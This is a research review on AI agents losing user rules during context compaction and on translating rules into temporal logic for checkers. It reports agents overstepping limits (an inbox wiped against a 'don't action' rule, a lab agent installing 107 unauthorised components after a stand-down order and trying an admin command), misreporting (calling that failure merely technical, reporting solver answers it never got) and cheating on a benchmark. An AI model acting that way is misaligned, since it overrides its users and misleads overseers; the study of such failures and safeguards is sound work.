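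Most benchmarks for long tasks state a fixed goal at the start, let the agent save its work to disk, and grade the finished product. An agent can therefore lose the rules on how to work and still score highly. Salle and colleagues show this with ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The instructions forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, 0.9 of these three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. The losses accumulate because each summary is based on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. Yet triggering compaction earlier, and so more often, made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

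How much harm these losses caused is less clear. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had survived (19%). In ProgramBench, they broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had lost it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. Both differences could be due to chance. In most of the ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it had broken a rule before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't be the reason.

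These results are compatible with the 87% in Ying and colleagues' experiment, because their simulation always gave the agent a chance to do the forbidden thing, while half of the lost constraints in the coding sessions never came up again. A lost rule is most dangerous when the forbidden action is the obvious next step, such as deleting emails the agent has just identified as junk.

### A stand-down order that didn't hold

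An agent can also act against an instruction when there is no sign that a summary removed it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes such a case in a university laboratory. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a new software tool immediately. A second agent that reviewed its work objected, and the head of the lab decided against the tool. The reviewing agent told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the message.

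Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to that day's technical problems. He replied "continué", which he normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn. It added 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the list of existing ones. It then tried to run a command with administrator rights, which the system blocked. It stopped when the head of the lab told it to.

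The order can be written as (¬install) W approve, the same form as Yue's rule. But the agent mentioned approval, which suggests that it still had some version of the order and had weakened it by treating any encouraging word as approval. A checker that relied on the agent to report approval would have allowed the installation.

The contrast with Yue's case isn't certain. The agent had acknowledged the order, but Cuadros and Maiga's logs don't show whether the message was still in its context six hours later. The agent's own explanations conflict, so they don't settle the question. The next day, it told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing, as if the problem were only technical. When the head of the lab questioned it later, it said that the stand-down order had conflicted with its general instruction to be proactive, and that the new article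 had seemed to invalidate the order.

The second explanation is more satisfying, but it isn't a record of what happened inside the model. Cuadros and Maiga treat it as a story the agent generated after the event, shaped by the questions, and base their analysis on the logs. The agent's mention of the order is also weak evidence that it had the order in view earlier, because the questions may have prompted it. OpenClaw's "Yes, I remember" is weak evidence for the same reason.

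### Keeping rules outside the summary

One remedy is to store the user's rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues did this with a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the rules survived, and compliance in the two-choice tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Changing the summary prompt to request that every rule be preserved worked less well. On the chat records, it raised survival to 25% for one model and 38% for another, compared with 90% for the separate list.

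The list might still have missed Yue's instruction. In the main tests, the rules began with "For the rest of this session", which marks them as lasting. The small model is told to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" came in the same sentence as the task, so the model could easily take it as applying only to that task. Wang and colleagues didn't try the list in their inbox experiment.

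A list meant to keep constraints from being dropped can also make an agent stricter than the user asked. Yue's rule ends when she approves, but the software, as Wang and colleagues describe it, only adds rules and skips duplicates. If the old rule stays on the list, the agent may keep refusing to delete messages after she has approved.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules survived when Claude Sonnet 4.6 compacted agents' standing instructions with Claude Code's own command, halving the text each time. After one round, 53% of the rules were left, and after five rounds, 10%. Their alternative classifies each line and copies the rules word for word, which preserved 96% over five rounds. Copying avoids paraphrases such as "ask before deleting", which would let an agent ask and then delete without waiting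 for an answer.

The 96% covers only the lines that the classifier recognised as rules. The classifier can miss a rule phrased as a fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A standard classifier based on GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of such rules. The researchers raised this to 90% by having the model estimate whether removing a line would make some action unsafe. The rules also have to fit in the space available. If they don't, the system reports that it can't compact the text safely, which is better than dropping a rule without warning.

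Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that after the incident, the OpenClaw agent edited a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. A user could put standing rules there before giving the agent access to an inbox. But since the agent can edit the file, it could later remove or reword those rules.

These methods only remind the model of the rule, and the agents in the inbox experiment still deleted mail in 13% of sessions after the user had repeated the rule. For a rule as simple as Yue's, the email program could instead refuse every deletion until she pressed a button. This would protect the inbox even if the agent had forgotten the rule or mistaken "keep going" for permission.

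## Software requirements translated into temporal logic

A rule that blocks every deletion until someone presses a button is easy to program because it is simple. For most rules, a person or a model first has to translate a sentence into a formula. The checker then enforces the formula, even if it differs from what the sentence meant. Dantas and colleagues point out that a checker with the wrong formula can report no violation in an unsafe plan.

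Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built software that translates English instructions into temporal logic formulas, then uses the formulas to build controllers for a two-wheeled vehicle. Translation was by far the weakest step. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, translated only 48% of the instructions correctly. When the translation was correct and the software supported the formula, it found a controller 97% of the time, and all of those controllers obeyed their formulas.

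### Two spacecraft requirements

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that finds the Sun and one that manages propulsion. Experts wrote the correct linear temporal logic (LTL) formula for each. GPT-4o (2024) translated 49 requirements correctly (43.8%) without examples, and DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024) translated 34.8% correctly.

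A parser accepted about 89% of GPT-4o's formulas as syntactically correct. The formulas contained 98.5% of the necessary propositions, the basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "dual mode is on". Most of the errors were semantic, meaning that the formulas combined the right propositions in a way that permitted the wrong executions.

One requirement covers the spacecraft's dual mode, in which it calculates its angle from two navigation modules. In this mode, the angle must be a weighted average of the two readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Let D mean that dual mode is on, A that the angle is the weighted average, S that the system has switched to a single module, and R that the GPS signal has returned.

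- Reference: G(D → (A U (S ∨ R)))
- GPT-4o: G((D ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬R) → A)

Ma and colleagues find three flaws in GPT-4o's formula. It translates "unless" as "and not", with no "until". D alone should trigger the rule, but GPT-4o lists it at the same level as two other conditions. GPT-4o also drops an implication early on, and the rest of the formula builds on that mistake.

The flattening and the lost implication do not change the meaning by themselves, because "if D and not S and not R, then A" allows the same runs as "if D, then if neither S nor R, A". The missing "until" does change which runs are allowed, as two short runs show.

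| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Reference | GPT-4o's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual mode ends early | D, A | none | S | Violated | Satisfied |
| Dual mode lasts to the end | D, A | D, A | D, A | Violated | Satisfied |

GPT-4o's formula is weaker than the reference. Whenever D holds and S and R don't, the reference also requires A at that moment, so every run that satisfies the reference satisfies GPT-4o's formula. Both rows satisfy GPT-4o's formula but not the reference.

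The second row casts doubt on the reference, though. Both modules work for the whole run, yet the reference rejects the run because strong until requires S or R to happen eventually. With weak until, the reference would accept this run, and the two formulas would differ only when dual mode ends before either event. If the spacecraft can leave dual mode only through S or R, they would be equivalent. An engineer who knew the system might therefore prefer GPT-4o's version.

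In the other example, GPT-4o made the opposite error and strengthened the constraint. The requirement says that in a certain mode (V), the output "will be set" to one of four types of calculation (O means any of the four). The reference is equivalent to G(V → F O), which allows the output to be set at a later step. GPT-4o wrote G(V → O), which requires O at every step where V holds. If the mode starts at step 1 and the output is set at step 2, the reference accepts the run but GPT-4o's formula rejects it, so a checker that used this formula would raise false alarms.

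To reduce such errors, Ma and colleagues had the model break each sentence into a tree of conditions, relations and propositions, then used fixed rules to build the formula from the tree. GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.4% with this method, up from 65.2% when it wrote the LTL directly.

### Exceptions that lift a duty and exceptions that forbid

Reading "unless" as "and not" is often right. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) translated Virginia's driving laws in *NEUROSTAR* and count this reading as correct. For example, drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle unless an officer directs otherwise. The officer's direction cancels the duty, so it makes sense to apply the duty only when no officer is directing traffic.

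The same pattern fails when the exception is itself a prohibition. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models from 2025 a set of 15 requirements from seven software specifications. Each model saw two worked examples and had five attempts at each requirement. The researchers checked the resulting 450 formulas by hand.

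| Model | Correct on a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63 |

Two requirements account for roughly 40% of the wrong formulas. One allows an operator to override an automatic mode, except under two special conditions called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of attempts were correct, and four of the six models never succeeded. GPT 5-mini wrote

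G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a is the automatic mode, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. Suppose EMCON is active and the system permits the override anyway. The left side of the implication is false, so the formula is true and the checker reports nothing. The formula keeps the permission (one step late, because of the X) and drops the prohibition, which needs its own clause: G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

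The other requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. Models got it right 27% of the time. They often wrote a rule for the caller but not for the listeners, or the reverse.

Newcomb and Ochoa had rated the first of these "medium" and the second "hard", yet every model got another "hard" requirement right on every attempt. That requirement describes what to do after a failed connection until one of several things happens, and its phrasing matches the LTL operators almost word for word.

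### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can guarantee correct syntax much more easily than correct semantics. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models useful for this work, because companies can run them without sending confidential requirements elsewhere. Their system can include the LTL grammar in the prompt, block any token that the grammar forbids, supply similar worked examples, and return the parser's error messages to the model. The table shows how Mistral-7B, a small model first released in 2023, did on 70 sentences.

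| Help given to Mistral-7B | Valid LTL (%) | Correct meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Grammar and token filter | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Grammar, filter and similar examples | 87.1 | 38.5 |
| Filter, examples and error messages | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Everything | 92.8 | 38.5 |

With all components enabled, 38 of the model's 65 valid formulas had the wrong meaning. The examples produced most of the improvement. The grammar rules could make results worse. For Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, adding the prompt grammar and the filter raised validity from 95.7% to 97.1% but lowered semantic correctness from 68.5% to 50.0%.

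A program can also detect formulas that no run can satisfy, which are contradictions, and formulas that every run satisfies, which forbid nothing. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) reject both kinds in *NeuroNL2LTL*. Together with the parser, these two tests caught 28.4% of their system's errors. The other 71.6% were formulas that passed but expressed a different rule from the requirement. GPT-4o's spacecraft formulas and GPT 5-mini's override formula would also pass both tests.

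Comparing several requirements can reveal a few more translation errors. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that conflict when taken together: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The system translated the second as "there are never any requests". Its consistency checker then found a conflict between just the second and third formulas, which pointed to the mistranslation. The check would not have revealed the mistake without the third requirement.

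### Why scores range from 8% to 93%

The table compares results for models without special training. The percentages are hard to compare because the tests differ in almost every respect.

| Study and material | Model and year | Correct (%) | Test of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah, 13 technical fields | GPT-4o, 2024 | 8.3 | Logical equivalence, supplied names |
| Ma and colleagues, spacecraft | GPT-4o, 2024 | 43.8 | Two experts |
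| Bayat and colleagues, vehicle instructions | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | 48.4 | Logical equivalence, supplied names |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract statements | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 62.8 | Logical equivalence |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract statements | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | 67.7 | Logical equivalence |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, 15 requirements | GPT 5.2, 2025 | 83 | Review by hand, any names |
| Saha and colleagues, short robot instructions | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, 2026 | 93.4 | Logical equivalence |

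The lowest score is mainly due to wrong names. Quansah and Bonnah supply a list in which, for example, q stands for "obstacle detection active", and the formula has to use q. GPT-4o often used names that weren't on the list, including ones it made up. With five examples, its score rose only to 14.7%, although it wrote valid formulas more often. Matching a sentence's words to a fixed list of propositions is called grounding. The need for grounding also helps explain why Opus 4.7 did worse on the vehicle instructions than on the abstract statements, which name the propositions ("prop_1 holds until prop_2").

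If the formula goes straight to a checker, a low score for bad grounding is fair, because the checker has no way to resolve a wrong name. The misnamed battery charger in U-Define raises the same problem.

Grounding can also go wrong when every name is on the list. One Virginia law defines aggressive driving through offences such as speeding and following too closely. Saha and colleagues' list had a single proposition for all of this, so the formula was G(¬ego_aggressive_driving), where "ego" is the car that has to obey. The formula is faithful to the law, but the program that decides whether the proposition holds has to apply the law's entire definition of aggressive driving.

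Accuracy also fell as Bayat and colleagues' formulas became more deeply nested and needed larger automata. The length of the English sentence made little difference once the researchers accounted for this complexity. They generated these abstract formulas at random, some with up to 80 symbols, so the 67.7% probably understates how well Opus 4.7 would translate ordinary rules.

Flaws in the test material also affect scores. The same researchers had language models paraphrase their sentences, then manually reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten points. The corrections could hardly have lowered any model's score, because every model had already failed on the paraphrases they reviewed. Saha and colleagues found that 76 of the 100 test items in one popular dataset also appeared in the training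 data.

### Three ways to mark a formula

The crudest measure is exact match, which compares the text of two formulas and so rejects correct answers that are written differently. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) used a related logic that can also express what a group of agents can guarantee. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, matched the reference text in 21.3% of cases without examples, but a language model judge accepted 69.4% of its answers. Similarly, Newcomb and Ochoa's most accurate model, GPT 5.2, was also the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same rule in different ways.

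Checking logical equivalence solves this problem because it compares the runs that two formulas allow instead of their text. The comparison is exact, but it depends on the reference formula being correct and on both formulas using the same names.

A language model judge can recognize when a different name doesn't change an answer's meaning, but some judges are stricter than others. Aruta and colleagues had experts label 599 answers, then measured how well six judges agreed with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.59, while GPT-5.4 scored only 0.24. The strict judges tended to reject harmless renamings, such as "error_state" for "error". Llama accepted 186 answers that both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had rejected, and the experts agreed with Llama on 160 of them.

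Equivalence with fixed names is the most relevant of the three for an agent whose rules go directly to a checker. A judge is more useful for evaluating drafts that an engineer will tidy up.

### Too strict or too loose

An equivalence check has one test for formulas that are too loose and another for those that are too strict. Quansah and Bonnah run both tests but report only whether a formula passed both. None of these LTL studies publishes the two results separately, though doing so would take almost no extra work.

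Newcomb and Ochoa list the faults in their study's wrong formulas, some of which had more than one. In 23 cases the formula could be true when the requirement was broken, in 32 it left out part of the requirement, and in 7 it added an implication that the requirement didn't contain. This is partial evidence that loose formulas are more common than strict ones. But the override requirement produced about 25 wrong formulas, so many of the 23 may come from that one requirement.

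Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 errors that had passed their sanity checks. In 28%, the model had confused "until" with a related operator, most often weak until or "release". On its own, weak until is looser than strong until. In 41%, part of the formula had the wrong scope, as when the system wrote (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The mistake in that example makes the rule stricter. If p and q are true and r is false at step 1, and q is false at step 2, the intended formula accepts the run and the system's formula rejects it.

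Saha and colleagues had no reference formulas for the driving laws. They took the shortest run that each formula forbids and asked people whether the law also forbids it. People said yes for 89 of 106 formulas (83.9%). This test can show that a formula is too strict but not that it is too loose, because people never judged a run that the formula allows.

The formula in the paper's showcase example is looser than the law it translates. The law requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic permits, but the formula uses F, "eventually". A driver could hold up an ambulance for ten minutes, pull over after it had gone, and still satisfy the formula.

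Studies of specifications for ordinary programs do report whether errors make a specification too weak or too strong. These specifications describe what code must accept and return, and they aren't written in LTL. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) classifies 61 errors in loop invariants, statements that must stay true each time a loop repeats. A quarter were too weak, a fifth were too strong, and a fifth were missing. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which paired numbers must have no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a condition so strict that it rejected correct solutions.

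Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found another kind of error, in which a model copies a program's mistake into the specification. They gave three 2026 models a requirement along with a program that failed to meet it. A faithful specification would reject the program. Of 1,730 valid specifications, 74 accepted it because they were too weak, and 111 accepted it because the model had copied its mistake. An agent that writes its checking rules after its plan could make the same error, so writing the rules first seems safer.

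Their results provide less evidence about strictness. To count as correct, a specification had to fail the program and reject more than 40% of the faulty test runs. It didn't have to accept the good runs, so a specification that rejected everything could qualify.

Testing a specification with cases it should reject, as well as cases it should accept, can expose errors in it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports four faulty specifications among 110 programs. One had too strong a condition on the output, and three had too weak a condition on the input. After the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. The same approach would work for a rule that requires approval before deleting email. The tests would include one run with a deletion before approval, one with a deletion after it, and one in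 which approval never comes.

### Sentences with more than one defensible formula

Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every request is followed by a grant" could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step, or at any later time. Andresel and colleagues discuss a harder example, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The benchmark's answer is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which applies when either a or b is false. Many readers would think both must be false, which gives the weaker formula G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c).

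Their model chose whichever reading appeared in the worked example it received. When the researchers removed examples that overlapped with this benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B matched the expert's formula for 18 of 36 difficult sentences and gave a defensible formula for 23, so five of its 18 apparent errors were reasonable readings.

"First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" is similarly ambiguous, because it may or may not forbid a visit to AP2 before AP1. The benchmark's answer allows the early visit, but Saha and colleagues argue that a person who says "first" means to forbid it. When they removed such sentences from two datasets, the average accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each given five examples, rose from 86.2% to 93.4% on one and from 76.5% to 97.4% on the other.

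Aruta and colleagues keep both readings of an ambiguous requirement. For "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", a model has to give one formula in which each rover can do this alone and another in which the rovers can do it together. That is a fair way to grade a translation, but a checker needs a single formula to enforce. If one reading is stricter, the checker could enforce that one, but it might then block plans that the user may have meant to allow.

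The better option is to ask the user what an ambiguous sentence means. A 2023 system called nl2spec shows the user which part of the formula each phrase produced and lets them correct the parts. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce, corrections raised accuracy on the 36 difficult sentences from 44.4% to 86.1% with Codex, and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. Both models are now very old, but a better model won't remove the ambiguity, because it is in the sentences themselves.

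Correcting parts of a formula still requires some knowledge of logic, and most users would find it easier to judge an example. Saha and colleagues have two models write four candidate formulas, then compute runs that some candidates accept and others reject. One of the models, Kimi K2.5, judges whether the original sentence allows each run, and both models use its answers to revise their formulas. The system could ask the user the same question: "May the robot go to AP2 before it has been to AP1?"

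The method would rarely require a clarifying question for short instructions. The four candidate formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the robot instructions, which average nine words, but for only 25% of the driving laws, which average 273. However, if all the candidates contain the same misreading, there is no disagreement to ask about, and the wrong formula goes to the checker.

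## Formalised statutes and contracts checked against their wording

Roundtrip verification is a way to check a single candidate formula for translation errors without a reference formula. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

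### Into logic, back to English, and into logic again

The check has four steps, and the model keeps no memory from one to the next.

1. The model formalises the rule.
2. The model sees only the formula and describes it in English.
3. The model sees only this description and formalises it.
4. A solver called Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

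The formulas are in first-order logic, which describes objects such as vehicles and roads, their properties and the relations between them. The researchers supplied a fixed vocabulary for each set of rules, so the two formulas couldn't differ just because the model had invented different names. That problem lowered some of the LTL scores.

When a rule failed, a model looked for the first step that had changed its meaning. The system repaired that step using the model's explanation and redid any later steps, for up to three rounds. A simpler method redid all three translations without a diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of rules that passed.

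| Rules and model | No repair | Everything redone | Diagnosed step repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Traffic, GPT with Claude's diagnoses | 61.3 | 84.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 |
| Wildlife, GPT with Claude's diagnoses | 67.1 | 85.5 | 94.7 |

A higher pass rate doesn't always mean better formalisations. If a diagnosis places the error in the third step, the repair rewrites only the second formula. The first formula, which a checker would use, stays the same. Claude placed the error in the third step in 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules. Those repairs are legitimate if the first formula was already correct, but in that case they only remove false alarms.

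The diagnoses are not very reliable. GPT blamed the first step in 83% of traffic cases and 97% of wildlife cases. When Amrollahi and colleagues dropped the instruction to examine the steps in order, GPT blamed the first step in only 9% of the traffic cases and 16% of the wildlife cases they retested, so its answers had depended largely on the order of the questions. One of the researchers diagnosed 11 of Claude's failures by hand and agreed with the system on seven.

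### What a pass predicts

To check whether passing rules had kept their meaning, the researchers used a small, older language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, rules that failed the solver's test had drifted 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the set of rules. The lowest ratio is based on very few drifted rules, 3 of the 22 that failed and 12 of the 128 that passed.

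Across all combinations of rules, models and repair methods, 16.2% of passing rules had drifted, compared with 28.7% of failing ones. Repair doesn't seem to have made rules pass by causing them to drift. Before any repair, 39 of 258 passing results had drifted (15.1%). Targeted repair turned another 120 failures into passes, and 18 of those had drifted (15.0%).

The comparison model also labels some back-translations "strengthened" or "weakened", but the "strengthened" label is unreliable. The back-translations tend to repeat the names in the vocabulary word for word, which makes them longer than the statute, and the comparison model counts the extra words as extra conditions. It gave this label to 21.7% of passing rules and only 15.5% of failing ones. "Weakened" was about equally common in both groups. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore left both labels out of their drift figure. This avoids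 a lot of noise, but the 16% also excludes any rule that really did become a little too strict or too loose.

A small human check found fewer errors than the solver flagged. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalisations without seeing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong. A gap at least this large between the two groups, in the same direction, would appear about one time in five even if the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness. The false alarms, which made up most of the failures, are more informative than this gap.

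No repair method could fix 26 of the rules. The researchers found four patterns among them:

- Missing vocabulary: the supplied list has no term for something in the rule, so the two formalisations use different substitutes.
- Compound conditions: the two formalisations arrange nested "ands" and "ors" differently.
- Exception clauses: the rule suspends a duty in some circumstances, the back-translation turns this into a positive statement, and the second formula ends up with the opposite meaning.
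- Conditional thresholds: a numerical limit depends on something else, and the translation often loses the dependency.

Texas traffic law has many rules with conditions and exceptions. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* bans driving on the left within 100 feet of an intersection, but outside towns the ban applies only if a sign or marking shows the intersection. The ban also exempts one-way roads and drivers turning left into a driveway.

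### Why a missing condition passes

The same code gives drivers two duties when they approach a school bus that has stopped for students with its signal on. They must stop before reaching the bus, and they may not proceed until the bus moves, its driver signals them on, or the signal goes off. Suppose a model forgets the second duty when it first formalises the rule. Let B mean that a driver approaches such a bus, S that the driver stops before reaching it, P that the driver proceeds, and C that one of the three events has happened. (The formulas here are in LTL to keep them short.)

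| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Correct formula | G(B → (S ∧ ((¬P) W C))) |
| First formula | G(B → S) |
| Back-translation | A driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signal on must stop before reaching it. |
| Second formula | G(B → S) |
| Solver's verdict | Equivalent, so the rule passes |

A driver who stops for a second and then passes the bus while children are crossing satisfies both formulas. The model has dropped a precedence constraint with the same form as "do not delete until I approve".

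Both formalisations can contain the same error without any coincidence, because the third step can't restore a condition that is missing from the only text it has. If the second and third steps were perfect, every rule would pass, however wrong the first formula was. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an error common to both formalisations escapes the check, but their description understates the problem, because accurate later steps make such errors more likely to pass.

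The check probably catches errors in the first formula indirectly. A rule that is hard to formalise is also hard to describe and to formalise again, so an error tends to occur at one of these steps. That would explain both why failing rules drift more often and why most of the failing formulas in the human check were faithful.

Missing exceptions pass the check for the same reason. If the first formula omits the exception for driveways, it forbids people who live near an intersection from turning left into their own homes, and the second formula will too.

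### Added contract terms and a second opinion on tax

Conditions that a model adds during formalisation also appear in the back-translation. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found such additions when they had five models formalise clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause required each party to return materials on request. The formalisation added permissions, return duties and survival clauses (terms that still apply after an agreement ends) that had no basis in the clause. At least the additions that restrict someone are invented constraints, although the prompt had encouraged additions by asking for background assumptions.

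It isn't always clear whether a conclusion adds to a contract's wording. The researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset according to strict logic and moved 71 from "follows from the contract" to "neither follows nor conflicts". In one of these, the contract limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, which assumes that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed or needed an extra assumption.

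Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run a solver and report its answer. Every model sometimes reported an answer that differed from the one the solver gave when run. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded). An agent's software should therefore read the result directly from the solver.

A formalisation from an independent source can reveal both omissions and additions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used newer models than the Texas study to turn US tax forms into programs with one function for each box. GPT-6's first attempt got every tested box right on 95% of the sample returns for 2025 and on all of those for 2024. Tax forms are easier to formalise than statutes because their instructions already spell out the calculation for ordinary taxpayers.

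The researchers then sampled 50 boxes from the version by Claude Opus 5.5 and looked for either a proof that each function was equivalent to a reference or an input on which the two differed. They proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven contained errors by Opus. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000. Sample returns can miss errors like these, since the 51 test returns exercised only about 73% of the programs' branches. However, this check requires someone to write the reference, which roundtrip verification is meant to avoid.

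### Comparing the description with the request

In the school bus example, the missing duty is easy to see when comparing the back-translation with the law instead of comparing the two formulas. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a back-translation with the original text. One model describes a specification in English without seeing the requirement behind it. A second model, the judge, compares the description with the requirement without seeing the specification.

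They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications. In 362 pairs, the specification is a contract for a small program in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its contract. In the rest, it is a statement of a competition problem in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which are systems for checking mathematical proofs.

In 182 of the Dafny pairs, the contract doesn't match the requirement. All 182 still pass verification because the verifier only checks the code against the contract. For example, if the requirement is to sort a list but the contract only requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the contract. Similarly, an agent that never deploys satisfies every rule about deployment.

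Another contract in the benchmark should describe removing the first element of a list but describes removing the last. In the first model's description, the result contained all elements except the last, and the judge detected the conflict with the requirement.

Researchers usually make test cases like these by introducing errors into correct specifications, so a judge could score well just by noticing that a specification looks edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues included 1,029 harmless rewrites, such as joining two conditions with "and", and labelled them faithful.

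The table compares the tool with a single model that sees both texts. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
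| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The tool beats the plain single model by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the single model with the list by 4.2 to 6.0. Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. On the Lean pairs, the tool caught 88.4% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. Someone willing to accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors might reasonably prefer the single model with the list for those pairs.

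Hiding the requirement from the first model helps catch errors. When that model could see the requirement, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, presumably because the model described what the specification should have been rather than what it was.

A stronger judge has less room to improve. GPT-5.6 Luna improved by 18.6 to 25.2 points over its single-model score. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 alone, improved by only 0.6 to 3.9 points and did about as well with just the list. These comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the specification. With the original judge, that version did worse than the other, so a strong judge might gain more from the other version.

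The mismatches are also easier to spot than many real ones, because nearly all come from mechanical or deliberate edits to correct material. In 92% of the Isabelle mismatches and 83% of the Rocq ones, the edit turned the whole statement into its opposite. Amster and colleagues cite a 2025 study, Mathesis, that used statements written by models and labelled by hand. In that study, comparing two English texts scored 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall, below the 0.85 scored by a direct judge.

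### Testing a formula by its consequences

One can test what follows from a formula instead of describing it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does this for theorems in Lean, using statements called probes. Each probe's logical relation to the original theorem should be known. A forward probe should follow from the theorem, and a backward probe should imply it. A program then tries to prove the same relations for the formalised version.

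One of their examples is the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) A forward probe might be the claim that every continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 has a maximum. A backward probe might be a more general theorem that also covers other kinds of space.

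Both forward and backward probes are necessary, because forward probes miss strengthened statements and backward probes miss weakened ones. Using only forward probes lowered the combined score for precision and recall from 0.91 to 0.80.

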